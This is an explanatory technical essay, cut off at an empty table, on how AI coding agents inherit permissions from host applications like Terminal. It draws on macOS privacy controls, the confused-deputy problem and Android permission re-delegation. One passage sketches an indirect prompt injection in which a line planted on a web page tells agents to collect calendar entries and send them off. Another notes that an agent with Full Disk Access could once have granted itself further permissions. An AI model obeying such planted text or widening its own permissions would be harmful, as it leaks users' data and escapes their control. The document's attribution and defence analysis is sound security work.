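# Consent inheritance and action attribution when AI agents run inside trusted tools

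## Permissions, processes and the question of who acted

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a command shell, files or web services. People often start an agent inside an application they already trust, such as a terminal or code editor, which is then called the host application. The operating system may let the agent use permissions that the user gave the host, often without a new prompt. This is called consent inheritance. It complicates attribution, which means using evidence to establish what person, program or agent caused an action, because several accurate records of one event can name different actors.

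Suppose a developer gives the terminal on a Mac Full Disk Access, perhaps because a backup script kept failing without it. According to Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac*, this setting lets an app "access all files on your computer, including data from other apps". Months later, the developer starts a coding agent in that terminal and asks it for a status report on the week. The agent writes and runs a short Python script. The script opens the files that store the developer's calendar, summarizes the week in a paragraph and sends it to a web service, using an access token that the developer had saved in a settings file. The Mac never prompts the developer to approve an agent's access to the calendar.

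Five systems take part, and each would name the actor in its own terms:

| System | Actor it would name |
|---|---|
| macOS privacy controls | The terminal application |
| File permission check in the operating system | The developer's user account |
| List of running processes | A Python process, started by a shell |
| Web service | The developer's account with that service |
| The agent's own transcript | The agent, running a command in answer to a prompt |

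macOS names the terminal because it looks for an application that is responsible for the process making the request. Qt's *The Curious Case of the Responsible Process*, by a maker of programming tools, describes a test with a small program that opened the calendar folder. When the tester launched it from the Mac's file manager, the permission dialog named the program. When the tester launched it from a terminal, the dialog named the terminal. In the developer's case no dialog appears, since Full Disk Access for Terminal extends to every command-line tool in its shell, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) warns.

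The agent is mentioned only in the transcript, which has the weakness that the agent writes it itself. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts coding agents in this respect with conventional operating systems, which keep an audit trail that the audited program cannot change.

### Processes, accounts, grants and tokens

A process is one running instance of a program. If the developer runs the same script twice, the kernel (the core of the operating system) creates two processes and gives each its own number. Nearly every process is the child of another process, the parent that started it. In the example, the terminal starts a shell, a program that reads commands. The shell starts the agent, the agent starts a second shell to run its command, and the second shell starts Python. This chain is the Python process's process lineage.

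The language model is not part of that chain. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a model does not act on the machine directly. It requests a tool, and the tool does the work, here through a shell and its child processes. The model usually runs on a vendor's servers, so the component that chose to open the calendar has no process ID on the developer's Mac, and even perfect kernel records could not identify it.

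Each process runs under a user account. On Linux, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user IDs, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, and macOS works the same way. Everything from the terminal down to the script therefore runs under the developer's account. According to Anthropic's documentation, a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can, unless the user has turned on sandboxing, which restricts commands at the operating-system level.

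A permission grant is a user's stored decision that an application may use some protected resource. Apple lists these grants by resource and by app, with separate entries for Calendars, Files and Folders, and Full Disk Access. The grants apply on top of ordinary file permissions. Full Disk Access cannot override a file permission restriction, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025). The script therefore has to pass two checks, one on the developer's account and one on the terminal's grant, and neither concerns the agent.

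An access token does a similar job online. It is data that a service issues so that a program can act for an account without the password. Many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Gallo (2026) notes in *Proof-of-Continuity* that a decision based on such a token alone depends on what the holder may do, not on the chain of events that led to the token's use.

In computer security, a principal is any person, account or program that a system can identify as a holder of permissions. In the example, the developer's account is a principal for the kernel, the terminal is one for the privacy controls, and the developer's online account is one for the web service. The agent is not a principal for any of these systems.

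This would matter less if programs had to specify which permission they were using, but mostly they don't. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user" ambient authority. The paper compares it to a world without keys, where doors open automatically for anyone allowed through. Unix files work this way. A program calls `open()` with a file's name and no credential, and the call succeeds or fails. The developer's script opens files like this. Its request doesn't refer to the terminal's Full Disk Access or the status report, so no log of the request can contain them.

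Miller and colleagues also explain why the principals in such systems are so broad. An access list has to name each principal it admits, and administrators can keep track of people far more easily than processes, which start and stop all day. So in practice, systems group processes under user accounts.

In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) tried to let a compiler read certain source files while keeping a coding agent out of them. But the compiler was a child of the agent's shell and ran under the same account, and the two programs' reads looked the same at the point of file access. A kernel can observe which process opened a file, what that process descends from and where its output goes, but not what the read was for. Roy's negative findings apply to an ordinary user, but an administrator could install a kernel policy that tells the two programs apart.

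### Hardy's compiler

Ambient authority is especially harmful when a program works for two parties at once. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy calls it a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Staff had modified it to collect statistics on which language features customers used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write files in its own home directory. That directory also held the billing information, in (SYSX)BILL.

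A customer who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer learned the name (SYSX)BILL and supplied it. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license and allowed the request. Tymshare lost its billing information when the compiler wrote the debugging output over it.

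Hardy has trouble finding anyone to blame. The code correctly wrote the debugging output to the file that the customer named. A check for names in SYSX would have blocked people with legitimate access to that directory, and a check for BILL alone would have missed the other sensitive files there. Hardy concludes that correct code became wrong when the staff added the license. From then on the compiler served "two masters", with some authority from each, and could not tell the operating system which authority to use for which file.

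Tymshare's fix was a new system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for BILL could not choose it as the output file.

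Miller and colleagues retell the story with the compiler holding direct permission to write BILL, a simplification they acknowledge. The original is closer to the developer's situation. Hardy's colleagues wanted the compiler to write one statistics file, but the available permission covered a directory, just as the developer wanted a backup script to work and the available setting covered the disk.

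Gallo puts the condition formally. Call the user U, the deputy D, and write a privilege as a pair (*o*, *r*), an operation on a resource. A confused deputy occurs when:

1. (*o*, *r*) is not among U's privileges;
2. (*o*, *r*) is among D's privileges;
3. U sends a request to D;
4. as a consequence of that request, D executes (*o*, *r*).

In Hardy's case *o* is writing and *r* is (SYSX)BILL. Read literally, the four conditions also cover the compiler's ordinary work. The customer may not write to STAT, but the compiler may, and it does so because the customer ran it. The conditions also cover a payment service, which moves money through banking systems that its customers cannot access. Gallo therefore also requires that the request designate the target and that the requester have had no right to *cause* the action, whether or not the requester could have performed it directly. This excludes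 writing to STAT, which is the compiler's own housekeeping, and the payment, which the customer was entitled to cause.

Whether the calendar example contains a confused deputy depends on where the instruction to read the calendar came from, which most of the systems in the table don't record. If the developer asked for a report that draws on the calendar, the first condition fails, because the developer is allowed to read it. But suppose the agent had opened a web page earlier in the session, and someone had planted a line there telling agents to collect calendar entries and send them off, which is an indirect prompt injection. That person has no right to the calendar, the agent has the means to read it, and the planted text caused the read, so all the conditions hold. The privacy controls, the file check, the process list and the web service would still list the same actors as before.

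Gallo's model alone does not settle such cases, because a manipulated program could treat an action caused by a request as one it started itself. Gallo leaves detecting this to future work.

The terminal is not a deputy under this definition, because it neither receives a request to read the calendar nor reads it. Roy uses the term more loosely, for any child program that inherits its parent's permission. The stricter usage seems better here because inheritance and deputies leave different traces and need different fixes.

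### Three routes to authority

The script could read the calendar because it inherited permission from the host application. The script's own process opened the files, using the developer's account and the access granted to the terminal. An agent's permissions can also pass to its sub-agents, the helper agents it starts for parts of a task, as Li and colleagues found in experiments on deployed coding agents.

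The upload used the developer's credentials. The web service has no information about terminals or process numbers, so it accepted the valid token and treated the request as the developer's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether policy and delegated authority allow it. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the user's authority for a particular action it takes with that token.

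If the developer had never given the terminal Full Disk Access, the agent could instead ask a more privileged program to list the week's events. This could be any program that already has calendar permission, perhaps the calendar application itself. Macs have a setting, which Apple calls Automation, for letting one app control another. The privileged program is then in the same position as Hardy's compiler, and Android researchers call this pattern permission re-delegation. Because the calendar application opens the files and normally does not descend from the agent, an investigator who follows only the agent's child processes will miss the read.

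Closing one route leaves the others open. If the developer revokes the terminal's Full Disk Access, the script may no longer be able to open the calendar files, but the token still works and the calendar application can still answer requests.

### Four questions in one

"Who did it?" combines four questions: whose permission the action used, which program executed it, what instruction led to it, and who is answerable for it. In simple cases all four have the same answer, as when a person opens their own file in an editor. Surapani and colleagues observe that with agents, the party that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different.

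In Hardy's case, the questions have different answers. The permission was the compiler's license, the program was the compiler, and the instruction was a file name that a customer typed. For the calendar read, the permission was the terminal's grant together with the developer's account, and the program was a Python process with a process ID and a parent process. With adequate logging, an operating system can provide evidence of both the permission and the program.

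The instruction behind an action is harder to trace. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) show in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that the same action, such as deleting a particular file, can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it. They define an idealized "instruction attribution function" that would identify which of an agent's inputs contained the instructions behind a given action. The function specifies what a security check would need to know, and they do not assume that a perfect version exists. Anyone can look up the field that holds a process's parent number, but no comparable field links a model's action to the sentence that prompted it, so an investigator has to infer the link from the workings of a neural network. A transcript helps by showing what the model had read before it acted, but in the planted-page case it would contain both the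 developer's request and the stranger's.

The answers to those three questions help establish who is answerable, but they don't settle it. In the calendar example, the candidates include the developer who granted the permission, an employer who set up the agent, the companies behind the agent and the terminal, and whoever planted text on a web page. Choosing among them requires facts that a process list doesn't contain, such as what each party had promised, what each could have foreseen and who could have prevented the harm. Hardy had a full account of the technical events and still traced the fault to the earlier decision to give the compiler its license.

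## Tracing which permissions an agent receives from its host application

On a Mac, whether the developer's script can read the calendar depends on which application macOS treats as responsible for the script. macOS uses the identity of this responsible process to decide privacy requests and to record the user's answers. Some of an agent's permissions therefore belong to another program, and anyone listing them has to identify that program.

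### How macOS decides a privacy request

Transparency, Consent, and Control (TCC) makes these decisions. It runs as a background service, `tccd`, and stores users' answers in databases. Qt describes one database for the whole Mac and one for each user. An Apple engineer explains in Apple's *Files and Storage* forum that Full Disk Access applies system-wide, while a Files and Folders grant applies to one user. On a shared Mac, if one person gives Terminal Full Disk Access, an agent that a second person starts in Terminal can use it too, within the limits of the second person's account.

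When a program tries to list a protected folder or read a file in it, macOS 26.4 goes through these steps, according to The Eclectic Light Company:

1. The request goes to `sandboxd`, a service that enforces restrictions on programs, and `sandboxd` queries TCC.
2. TCC works out the attribution chain, which leads from the program that wants the file to the application responsible for it.
3. TCC looks for Full Disk Access for that application. If the application has it, the read goes ahead.
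4. Otherwise, TCC looks for a stored answer about the specific location, such as the Documents folder. A yes allows the read and a no blocks it.
5. If there is no stored answer, macOS shows the user a dialog and saves the response.

TCC checks Full Disk Access first, so this permission overrides a refusal for a single folder. The Eclectic Light Company turned off a test app's access to Documents, gave the app Full Disk Access and found that it could read Documents again. If Full Disk Access is turned off, TCC moves on to the next check instead of denying access.

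The Eclectic Light Company's *How privacy protection is enforced through the Attribution Chain* describes a test similar to the calendar example, on macOS Mojave (2018). The tester entered `ls ~/Library/Calendars` in Terminal to list the calendar folder with a small program called `ls`. TCC logged `ls` as the program seeking access and Terminal as the responsible application. The permission dialog named Terminal, and the tester refused access. After the tester gave Terminal Full Disk Access and reopened it, the same command worked without a dialog. TCC again traced the request from `ls` to Terminal, so its log can show a program that does not appear in the settings.

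Unlike Terminal, other applications have to include a usage description, a sentence explaining why they want the data. If the responsible application has none for the calendar, TCC normally refuses the request without showing the user a dialog. An agent in a third-party editor can therefore fail to read the calendar without the user being asked for permission.

macOS allows some file access without checking these stored answers. In tests on macOS 26.4, The Eclectic Light Company found that TCC restricted reading from folders such as Documents but not writing to them. When a user opens a folder through the standard Open dialog, macOS treats that choice as permission and records it in a hidden attribute on the folder, `com.apple.macl`. The Eclectic Light Company showed that an app can keep this access while the settings show it as disabled, so the settings can understate what a host application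 can read.

### The Qt experiment

Qt's tester confirmed what the permission dialogs had suggested with a command built into macOS, `sudo launchctl procinfo`. It prints details of a running process, including the path of its responsible process. For the test program, MyApp, the result depended on how it had started:

| Where MyApp started | Responsible path |
|---|---|
| iTerm2, a terminal | `/Applications/iTerm.app/Contents/MacOS/iTerm2` |
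| Finder, or the `open` command | `…/MyApp.app/Contents/MacOS/MyApp` |
| LLDB, a debugger | `…/MyApp.app/Contents/MacOS/MyApp` |
| CLion, a code editor | `/Applications/CLion.app/Contents/MacOS/clion` |
| Visual Studio Code, a code editor | `/Applications/Visual Studio Code.app/Contents/MacOS/Electron` |

The program and the user were the same each time. When the tester ran MyApp directly in iTerm2, it became a descendant of iTerm2, and TCC traced its process lineage up to the terminal. The `open` command instead launches the application through `launchd`, the process that starts other programs on a Mac. MyApp then does not descend from the terminal and is responsible for itself.

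An agent can also run `open`. An application started this way needs its own permissions, but it won't appear in a list of the agent's child processes.

Inheritance makes sense for the case Apple had in mind. The Apple engineer's forum post describes an app with a small helper tool inside it. If the helper needs a permission, the dialog should show the app's name, and the user's decision should cover the whole app. The same rule applies to an agent in a terminal, even though the agent may come from a different company and do things the terminal's maker never planned.

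Qt's tests predate the 2022 release of Qt Creator 7, but later evidence supports the main result. In *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure*, an Apple engineer describes a test on macOS 15.7.1 in which a child process used its parent's permission to monitor keyboard and mouse input. In a forum report titled *Issue*, a developer on macOS 26.1 started a screen-capture program from inside other applications, such as Terminal and Visual Studio Code, and the permission list showed the parent application instead of the program.

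The evidence for macOS 27 is less direct. Apple's engineer revised the forum post in September 2026 to cover a macOS 27 feature and kept the explanation of responsible code, but the post only describes the behavior and doesn't repeat the experiment. In *Which application is taken in consideration with TCC*, the engineer also declines to explain the implementation because it is "both complex and subject to change". Running `launchctl procinfo` on the Mac in question is therefore safer than relying on the table.

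### How a parent can disclaim a child

LLDB got a different result from the code editors because it disclaims responsibility for the programs it starts. A macOS program can set options for a new process before launching it. Qt found a function in LLDB's source code, `responsibility_spawnattrs_setdisclaim`, that sets an option making the new process responsible for its own permissions.

Qt had a practical reason to copy this. Qt Creator, its tool for writing and running applications, had accumulated usage descriptions for contacts, calendars and photos. Qt Creator didn't need them itself, but its users' applications did, and those applications worked only if Qt Creator, as the responsible process, carried the descriptions. Once Qt Creator disclaimed responsibility for these applications, Qt could remove the descriptions. The applications also stopped inheriting some of Qt Creator's entitlements,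 which are permissions that a developer writes into an app's code signature. Qt warned that some applications would have to declare their own.

A terminal or editor could treat an agent the same way. TCC would then show dialogs in the agent's name and store the answers separately from the host's, which would help with both consent and attribution. The agent's child processes would normally inherit from it, so TCC would attribute the Python script in the calendar example to the agent. Users would see more dialogs, especially if a terminal disclaimed every command and not only agents. The host application's developers decide whether to do this, and users have no setting for it.

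### The agent in Xcode 26.3

The Claude agent in Xcode 26.3, an early 2026 version of Apple's programming environment, did get its own entry. In *Xcode 26.3 Claude Agent can't access Desktop folder*, drewolbrich describes accidentally refusing the agent access to the Desktop. The prompt was a surprise because Xcode's ordinary Claude chat could already read attached files from there.

The TCC database had separate entries for the agent's access to the Desktop and Downloads folders, and both identified the agent by a file path ending in `CodingAssistant/Agents/Versions/26.3/claude`. This attribution is better than in a terminal because the stored permission decision applies to the agent's executable and not to Xcode as a whole.

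But the user couldn't change the answer. The agent didn't appear under Files and Folders in System Settings. Apple's command for resetting permissions, `tccutil`, rejected the path because it requires a bundle identifier, the unique name of a packaged application. iClarified (2026) reported that Apple acknowledged the blocked folders as a known issue. drewolbrich eventually deleted the entry from the database by hand. That workaround no longer works in macOS 27, which prevents apps from accessing the local TCC database directly, according to release notes that Tsai (2026) quotes.

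A file path is also an unreliable way to identify an agent. This one contains a version number, so an update could move the agent to a new path, and an earlier permission decision might not carry over.

Other programs have also been missing from System Settings. *Issue* reports that on macOS 26.1, a program outside an app bundle could get screen-recording permission and use it without ever appearing in the list. An Apple engineer called this a bug and had seen reports of the same problem with Full Disk Access. An agent's absence from the settings is therefore weak evidence that it has no permissions of its own.

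### Failed inheritance and shared identities

Inheritance can also fail when a developer relies on it. *TCC Permission Inheritance Failure* began with a report from a company whose monitoring product had a main app written in Swift and a helper written in Python. Users gave the main app permission to record the screen and monitor input, but the company said the helper couldn't use these permissions, even though the app had started it as a child process. The Apple engineer's successful test, posted in reply, showed that inheritance can work in a similar arrangement, but the discussion didn't establish why the company's helper failed. According to the engineer, a child can do things that break the chain, and macOS doesn't always follow the chain as developers expect.

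Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, connected it to Xcode through a tool server, a program that gives an agent a set of actions to choose from. macOS kept asking whether to allow "cursor-vscode" to access Xcode, even after they clicked Allow. *Repeated macOS TCC prompt "Allow cursor-vscode to access Xcode" when using xcode-tools* traces this to the helper process that launched the server. The helper lacked the entitlement for controlling other apps, and its bundle identifier was a generic one from Electron, the framework Cursor is built on.

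Cursor's staff confirmed the missing entitlement. But in their test on macOS 26.4, with Safari, Calendar and Keynote, a single approval survived a restart. Another user saw several prompts in a row when running multiple agents. In May 2026 or later, a second thread under the same title reported the problem again, and its author had needed to click Allow only once with Claude Code. The missing entitlement is a plausible cause, but Cursor's test suggests something else also contributes. The dialog doesn't help the user decide, since it doesn't show which tool server is involved or which agent called it.

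A grant can also cover far more than the user intended. Many agents and tools are JavaScript programs that run through a shared program called `node`. Accessibility permission lets a program control other apps. *macOS permissions*, part of the documentation for the AI agent OpenClaw, warns that if `node` receives this permission, any JavaScript package launched through the same copy of `node` may inherit it. The documentation recommends giving the permission to a signed app with its own bundle identifier instead.

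Apple's engineer describes the same problem for scripts in general: macOS can't distinguish what a script does from what its interpreter does, so permission granted to the interpreter applies to every script it runs. If the developer in the calendar example had given Full Disk Access to Python instead of Terminal, unrelated Python scripts could have received that access too. Apple suggests packaging the script as a standalone program to avoid this.

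An application may be unable to read a folder even when it has the correct permission. In *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, a user reported that Terminal and iTerm2 could no longer read certain folders inside Documents, although both had Full Disk Access. Claude Code had worked in those folders after an update, and the user suspected that the `com.apple.macl` attribute was the cause. Nobody in the discussion confirmed this.

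### What macOS 27 changed

macOS 27, which Apple calls Golden Gate, moved each user's TCC database to a protected system location. Previously, a program with Full Disk Access could modify the user's privacy settings, according to a developer whom Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, quotes. An agent in a terminal with Full Disk Access could in principle have given itself further permissions. A commenter on the same page reports that the system-wide database stayed where it was. The commenter could still write to both databases after turning off System Integrity Protection, which guards system files.

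Apple also restricted access to some folders where applications keep their data. The Eclectic Light Company's *What just changed in XProtect?* (2026) examines a policy file that Apple added to its built-in malware protection in August. The file covers Discord, four browsers (Chrome, Brave, Edge and Firefox) and three cryptocurrency wallets (Ledger Live, Exodus and Wasabi). For each application, the file specifies a folder and the developer whose code may open it.

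The Eclectic Light Company had to infer what the file was for, but a developer quoted by Tsai saw its effect. Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder but could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. An agent in a terminal therefore loses access to some valuable data, since browser profiles can contain saved logins, but the protection covers only applications on Apple's list.

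macOS has also changed its default for containers, the folders it reserves for a particular app or group of apps. It used to ask the user when a program tried to read another developer's container. It now denies access without asking, and the user can change this only in Privacy & Security settings. Crosley points out in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* that a program can still get a normal-looking path to the container. The program fails only when it tries to read the container, and the failure can look like a missing file. An agent could then wrongly tell the user that the data doesn't exist.

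None of these changes gives an agent in a terminal its own identity. Apple announced further restrictions in October 2026 and included them in the second beta of macOS 27.3 that November. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, reports that when a user adds an app, the default button is now "Choose Folders". Granting Full Disk Access requires several confirmations and a password. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, describes a similar limit for automation tools, under which a user could let a tool control Mail but not Messages.

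These options let users give a host application less access, which leaves less for an agent to inherit. However, users still choose for the host as a whole, and Apple has confirmed that earlier grants remain in effect. After the update, Terminal would still have the Full Disk Access that the developer gave it months ago.

### Ordinary inheritance on Windows and Linux

Windows and Linux normally have no comparable step for file access by desktop programs. On Linux, a child process inherits its parent's user IDs, which normally determine which files it can access. On Windows, the standard `CreateProcess` function starts the child in its parent's security context. Windows stores this context in an access token, a data structure that lists the user, the user's groups and any special privileges. These tokens are unrelated to the access tokens that web services issue.

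On Linux and Windows, an agent in a terminal or editor can normally open any file that the user can open. Neither system checks whether the user approved the terminal's access to that file. However, programs such as `sudo` on Linux can run with another account's authority, and a Windows user can start a program as an administrator. A sandbox or a separate account, which Windows now offers for some agents, can reduce an agent's access.

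macOS has this ordinary layer too, but its privacy controls give Mac users a permission they can take away from the host application. On Windows and Linux, a user who wants to keep an agent out of the calendar usually has to restrict the agent's process or account. The file check there also offers less evidence, because it is based on the account and involves no responsible application.

### Listing an agent's effective permissions

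No single screen or command on a Mac lists everything an agent can reach. *Detecting Full Disk Access on macOS 27* contains a reply from an Apple engineer confirming that an app can't even ask macOS whether it has Full Disk Access. The engineer advised the maker of a backup program to test the locations that matter, in a way that matches the real backup as closely as possible. The same approach works for an agent, combined with the checks described above:

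1. **Find the processes.** Start the agent in the usual way and have it run a command that stays open for a few minutes. Note the process IDs of the agent and the command. In the calendar example, the command is the Python script.
2. **Find the responsible process.** Run `sudo launchctl procinfo` on both IDs, since the agent and its child could have different responsible processes. The developer should see Terminal for both.
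3. **Read the settings.** Write down what the responsible application has in Privacy & Security, starting with Full Disk Access. Look for separate entries for the agent and for interpreters such as Python or `node`. Here, Terminal has Full Disk Access.
4. **Note the other limits.** These include the account's file permissions and any sandbox around the agent. The developer owns the calendar files and has no sandbox turned on.
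5. **Test from inside the agent.** Have the agent list the calendar folder and a few other sensitive locations. A new terminal window isn't a good substitute, because it bypasses any restrictions on the agent. "Permission denied" points to ordinary file permissions, while "Operation not permitted" points to a sandbox, privacy controls or security software.
6. **Check the log.** TCC's log entries for the test should show the attribution chain. If they identify something other than Terminal as responsible, step 3 covered the wrong application.
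7. **List what lies outside these grants.** Look for saved access tokens, and check under Automation which other programs Terminal may control.

The test in step 5 can change the permissions, because macOS saves the answer to any dialog the test triggers. Over a remote connection with no graphical login, macOS can't show a Files and Folders dialog, so it denies the request unless it already has a saved answer. The same agent may therefore have less access over such a connection.

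For the developer's Mac, the list should look like this:

| Resource | What gives the agent access | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar files | The developer's account and Terminal's Full Disk Access | Readable without a dialog |
| Documents and Desktop | The same | Readable, even if Terminal has a refusal for either folder |
| Firefox profile on macOS 27 | An exception in Privacy & Security, if the user has made one | Probably blocked; needs a test |
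| Other developers' containers on macOS 27 | Permission in Privacy & Security | Needs a test |
| Web service | The saved access token | Usable whatever the privacy settings |

The developer can then turn off Terminal's Full Disk Access, reopen Terminal and repeat the test. If macOS still behaves as it did in the 2018 test and has no stored answer, it will prompt the developer to allow or deny Terminal access to the calendar. Allowing it would restore calendar access for the agent and every other tool run in Terminal, while denying it would also block any calendar scripts the developer runs there.

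## Checking whether an untrusted request can borrow a trusted program's permissions

Even with Terminal's Full Disk Access turned off, the agent can still ask another program to read the calendar. Android researchers have studied this problem, called permission re-delegation, since around 2010. They have searched phones for applications that would act for less privileged ones and designed several methods for taking into account which application made the request.

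### How Android applications make requests

Android separates apps more strictly than desktop systems usually do. It normally gives each app its own user ID, private files and permissions. A calendar app and a game on the same phone are therefore separate principals, even though the same person uses both.

Applications send each other messages through Binder, Android's system for passing requests between processes. Binder gives the recipient the sender's user ID, which the sender can't forge. Each application declares which of its components accept messages from other applications. Some of these components display a screen, while others work in the background.

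The recipient can check whether the sender has a particular permission, but it doesn't have to. If the recipient then calls a protected system function, Android checks the recipient's permission, not the original sender's.

### The 2011 search for vulnerable applications

In *Permission Re-Delegation*, Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) examined 872 applications: the 16 core ones that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free ones and the 100 most popular paid ones. They started with each application's manifest, which lists its permissions and public components. They considered an application at risk if it had sensitive permissions and a background component that any other application could contact. This was true of 320 applications (37%), including 11 of the 16 core ones.

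A manifest doesn't show whether an application checks its callers while running, so some of the 320 could have been safe. But in a random sample of 50 applications with public components, only one used such a check to protect a background component.

Felt and colleagues disassembled the at-risk core applications and mapped which functions called which. They searched the map for paths from a public component to a protected system function, then built test cases to see whether an outside request triggered the protected action. They found 15 vulnerabilities in five applications: Settings, Desk Clock, Phone, Music and Launcher. There were probably more, because their tool missed some kinds of function calls and they could test only part of Android's interface.

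One vulnerability was in Settings, which sent a message to a background component when a user pressed certain buttons. The component then turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or GPS on or off. It accepted the same message from any application, so an application without the necessary permissions could control all three without the user seeing any sign of the request. As with Hardy's compiler, the program performing the action had permission to do it. The Android team confirmed and fixed several of the 15 vulnerabilities.

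The same search works on the developer's Mac. The developer can look for programs that accept requests from Terminal and have a permission Terminal lacks. The calendar application is one candidate, if the Automation settings let Terminal control it. To test it, the developer can turn off Terminal's Full Disk Access and tell the agent to request one harmless event from the calendar application. If the application returns the event, the agent can still read the calendar.

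### IPC Inspection

Felt and colleagues proposed a defense called IPC Inspection, where IPC stands for inter-process communication. When an application receives a message, it keeps only the permissions that it shares with the sender. Write *P*(*D*) for the permissions of the recipient, or deputy, and *P*(*R*) for those of the requester. After *R* sends *D* a message:

- new *P*(*D*) = old *P*(*D*) ∩ old *P*(*R*)
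- new *P*(*R*) = old *P*(*R*)

Suppose a calendar application has the permissions {calendar, contacts, internet} and a game has {internet, camera}. The game asks the calendar application for this week's events. The calendar application's permissions become:

{calendar, contacts, internet} ∩ {internet, camera} = {internet}

Android now blocks the calendar application from reading the calendar. The calendar application doesn't gain the camera permission, because an intersection can only remove permissions. The game keeps both of its own permissions.

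Sending the request through another application doesn't help the game. If the game goes through a notes application with the permissions {calendar, internet}, the notes application drops to {internet} before it contacts the calendar application, which then also drops to {internet}.

The reductions also accumulate. If a backup application with only {calendar, contacts} then messages the same running copy of the calendar application, that copy is left with {internet} ∩ {calendar, contacts}, which is empty. A user looking at the calendar would see it stop working. To avoid this, the Android prototype starts a separate copy of the application to handle any message that would reduce its permissions, so the user's copy keeps all of its permissions.

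Some applications, such as a music player that runs in the background, can't easily run as several copies. Their developers can ask Android to keep a single copy, but that copy loses permissions with each message from a less privileged sender until it exits. To prevent this, the application can reject messages from senders that lack the right permissions.

The prototype blocked all the attacks Felt and colleagues had built. It does not stop an application from sharing data it collected earlier for its own purposes, such as a stored location. A deputy could also save a request and carry it out later with full permissions, though Felt and colleagues expected this to be rare in well-meaning applications.

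### Legitimate requests that break

Beer Cloud, an application that found bars serving a particular beer, relied on a separate barcode scanner to identify the beer. Beer Cloud had no camera permission and didn't need one. The scanner had the permission and asked the user before taking privileged actions. IPC Inspection, a rule meant to limit permissions, would remove the scanner's camera permission when Beer Cloud sent it a request. Beer Cloud's developer could fix this by requesting camera access too, but then Beer Cloud could also use the camera directly.

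Felt and colleagues found similar problems elsewhere. A file browser would need internet permission to share files through Gmail. ScrobbleDroid, which tracked the songs a user played, would need four extra permissions to contact the music player, although the player's background service didn't use all four. In a random sample of 20 applications, 11 deliberately offered services to other applications or used such services, so their developers might have needed to make changes.

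As an alternative, Felt and colleagues suggested asking the user to approve both applications together. Android could ask whether Beer Cloud and the scanner may use the camera, then restore the scanner's permission for that request. They did not build this prompt for Android.

Felt and colleagues also decided that a reply should not reduce the permissions of the application that receives it. When the scanner returns a barcode, Beer Cloud keeps its location permission, even though the scanner doesn't have that permission. Otherwise Beer Cloud couldn't send the user's location to its server to find nearby bars. They recognized that a malicious reply could manipulate a privileged application, but they considered this uncommon and did not defend against it.

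### Quire and the call chain

*Quire* (Dietz, Shekhar and colleagues, 2011) attaches the list of earlier callers to a request. If application A contacts B and B then contacts C, C receives the names of both A and B, whereas normally it would receive only B's. In the paper's example, an application without location permission sends a request to a mapping application, which then contacts the phone's location service. The location service checks every application on the list and refuses the request because the first one lacks permission.

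This check has the same effect as an intersection, but a deputy can opt out. The mapping application can drop the earlier callers from the list and make the request on its own authority, which its developer might choose in order to offer a limited service to applications without location permission. Beer Cloud could keep working without a camera permission if the scanner's developer made that choice. Quire passes the list along by default, so a developer who never thinks about the problem gets the safer behavior.

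An application can also add false names to the list of earlier callers. Dietz and colleagues argue that it has no reason to, since every extra name can only reduce what the request may do. That is a good argument about access, but it is weaker when the list is used as evidence of where a request came from. An application that already has few permissions to lose could make an innocent one look like the source.

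Quire's signed statements offer better evidence. An application signs a message with a key that it shares with an operating-system service, which can later confirm which application wrote the message and that nobody changed it. Android can also pass the call chain and signed statements to a remote server. In Dietz and colleagues' demonstration with a payment application, the server could tell which phone sent a purchase order, which application created the order and that the payment application had approved it. The server has to trust the phone's operating system, and an application could produce false statements if a user grants it full control of the phone.

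### A monitor in the operating system

Two malicious applications can cooperate to avoid Quire's call chain because applications can drop it. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, 2012) describes an attack in which an application with microphone access captures a credit card number spoken during a call and passes it to a second application, which has internet access and sends it to the attacker. Neither application is a confused deputy, since both work for the attacker.

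Bugiel and colleagues therefore moved the record-keeping into Android itself. Their system tags messages with the sender's user ID and maintains a graph of applications, files, network sockets and the connections between them. It checks a central policy before allowing a new connection. One rule stops two untrusted applications from combining access to phone calls with access to the internet. A separate monitor in the kernel covers files and sockets, which applications can use to communicate without Binder.

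In a test with 50 popular applications and 25 users, the system detected every attack that Bugiel and colleagues tried and blocked no legitimate communication. They had expected some false alarms because several rules were broad. The test was small. The system also requires someone to decide in advance which combinations of permissions are dangerous, whereas IPC Inspection needs no such policy.

### What each design records about the requester

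Android 12 (API level 31) added an official call chain, which Android Developers' *AttributionSource* describes. An application that reads protected data for another can name the other as the next recipient. The data source then checks that every application in the chain has permission and, if the data is sensitive, records the access under the whole chain. A speech recognizer could use this when it listens through the microphone for another application.

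If the recognizer doesn't name the other application, Android records the access as the recognizer's own. An application can also create an attribution chain of itself and one other application without any verification. Longer chains are harder to fake because the applications in them have to take part.

| Design | Evidence of who asked | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
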